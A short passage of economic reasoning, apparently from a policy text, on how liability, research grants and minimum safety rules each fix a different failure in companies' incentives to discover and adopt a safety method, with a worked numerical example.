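With liability alone, each company would save $15 million by using the method, after paying to apply it, which is too little for any one of them to spend $60 million discovering it. With a grant alone, the method is free to obtain, but no company gains by using it. Companies fail to count harm to bystanders, which liability corrects, and the value of a discovery to others, which the grant corrects.

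Liability can sometimes make the grant unnecessary. The five companies would together save $75 million, so they could profitably share the cost of the discovery if they could stop one another from free-riding. A grant can also be enough without liability if customers notice the improvement and pay for it.

Liability may not lead a company to use a safety method, even if a grant paid for its discovery, when an accident would cost far more than the company owns. A minimum safety rule could then require companies to use the method, if inspectors can check that they do.
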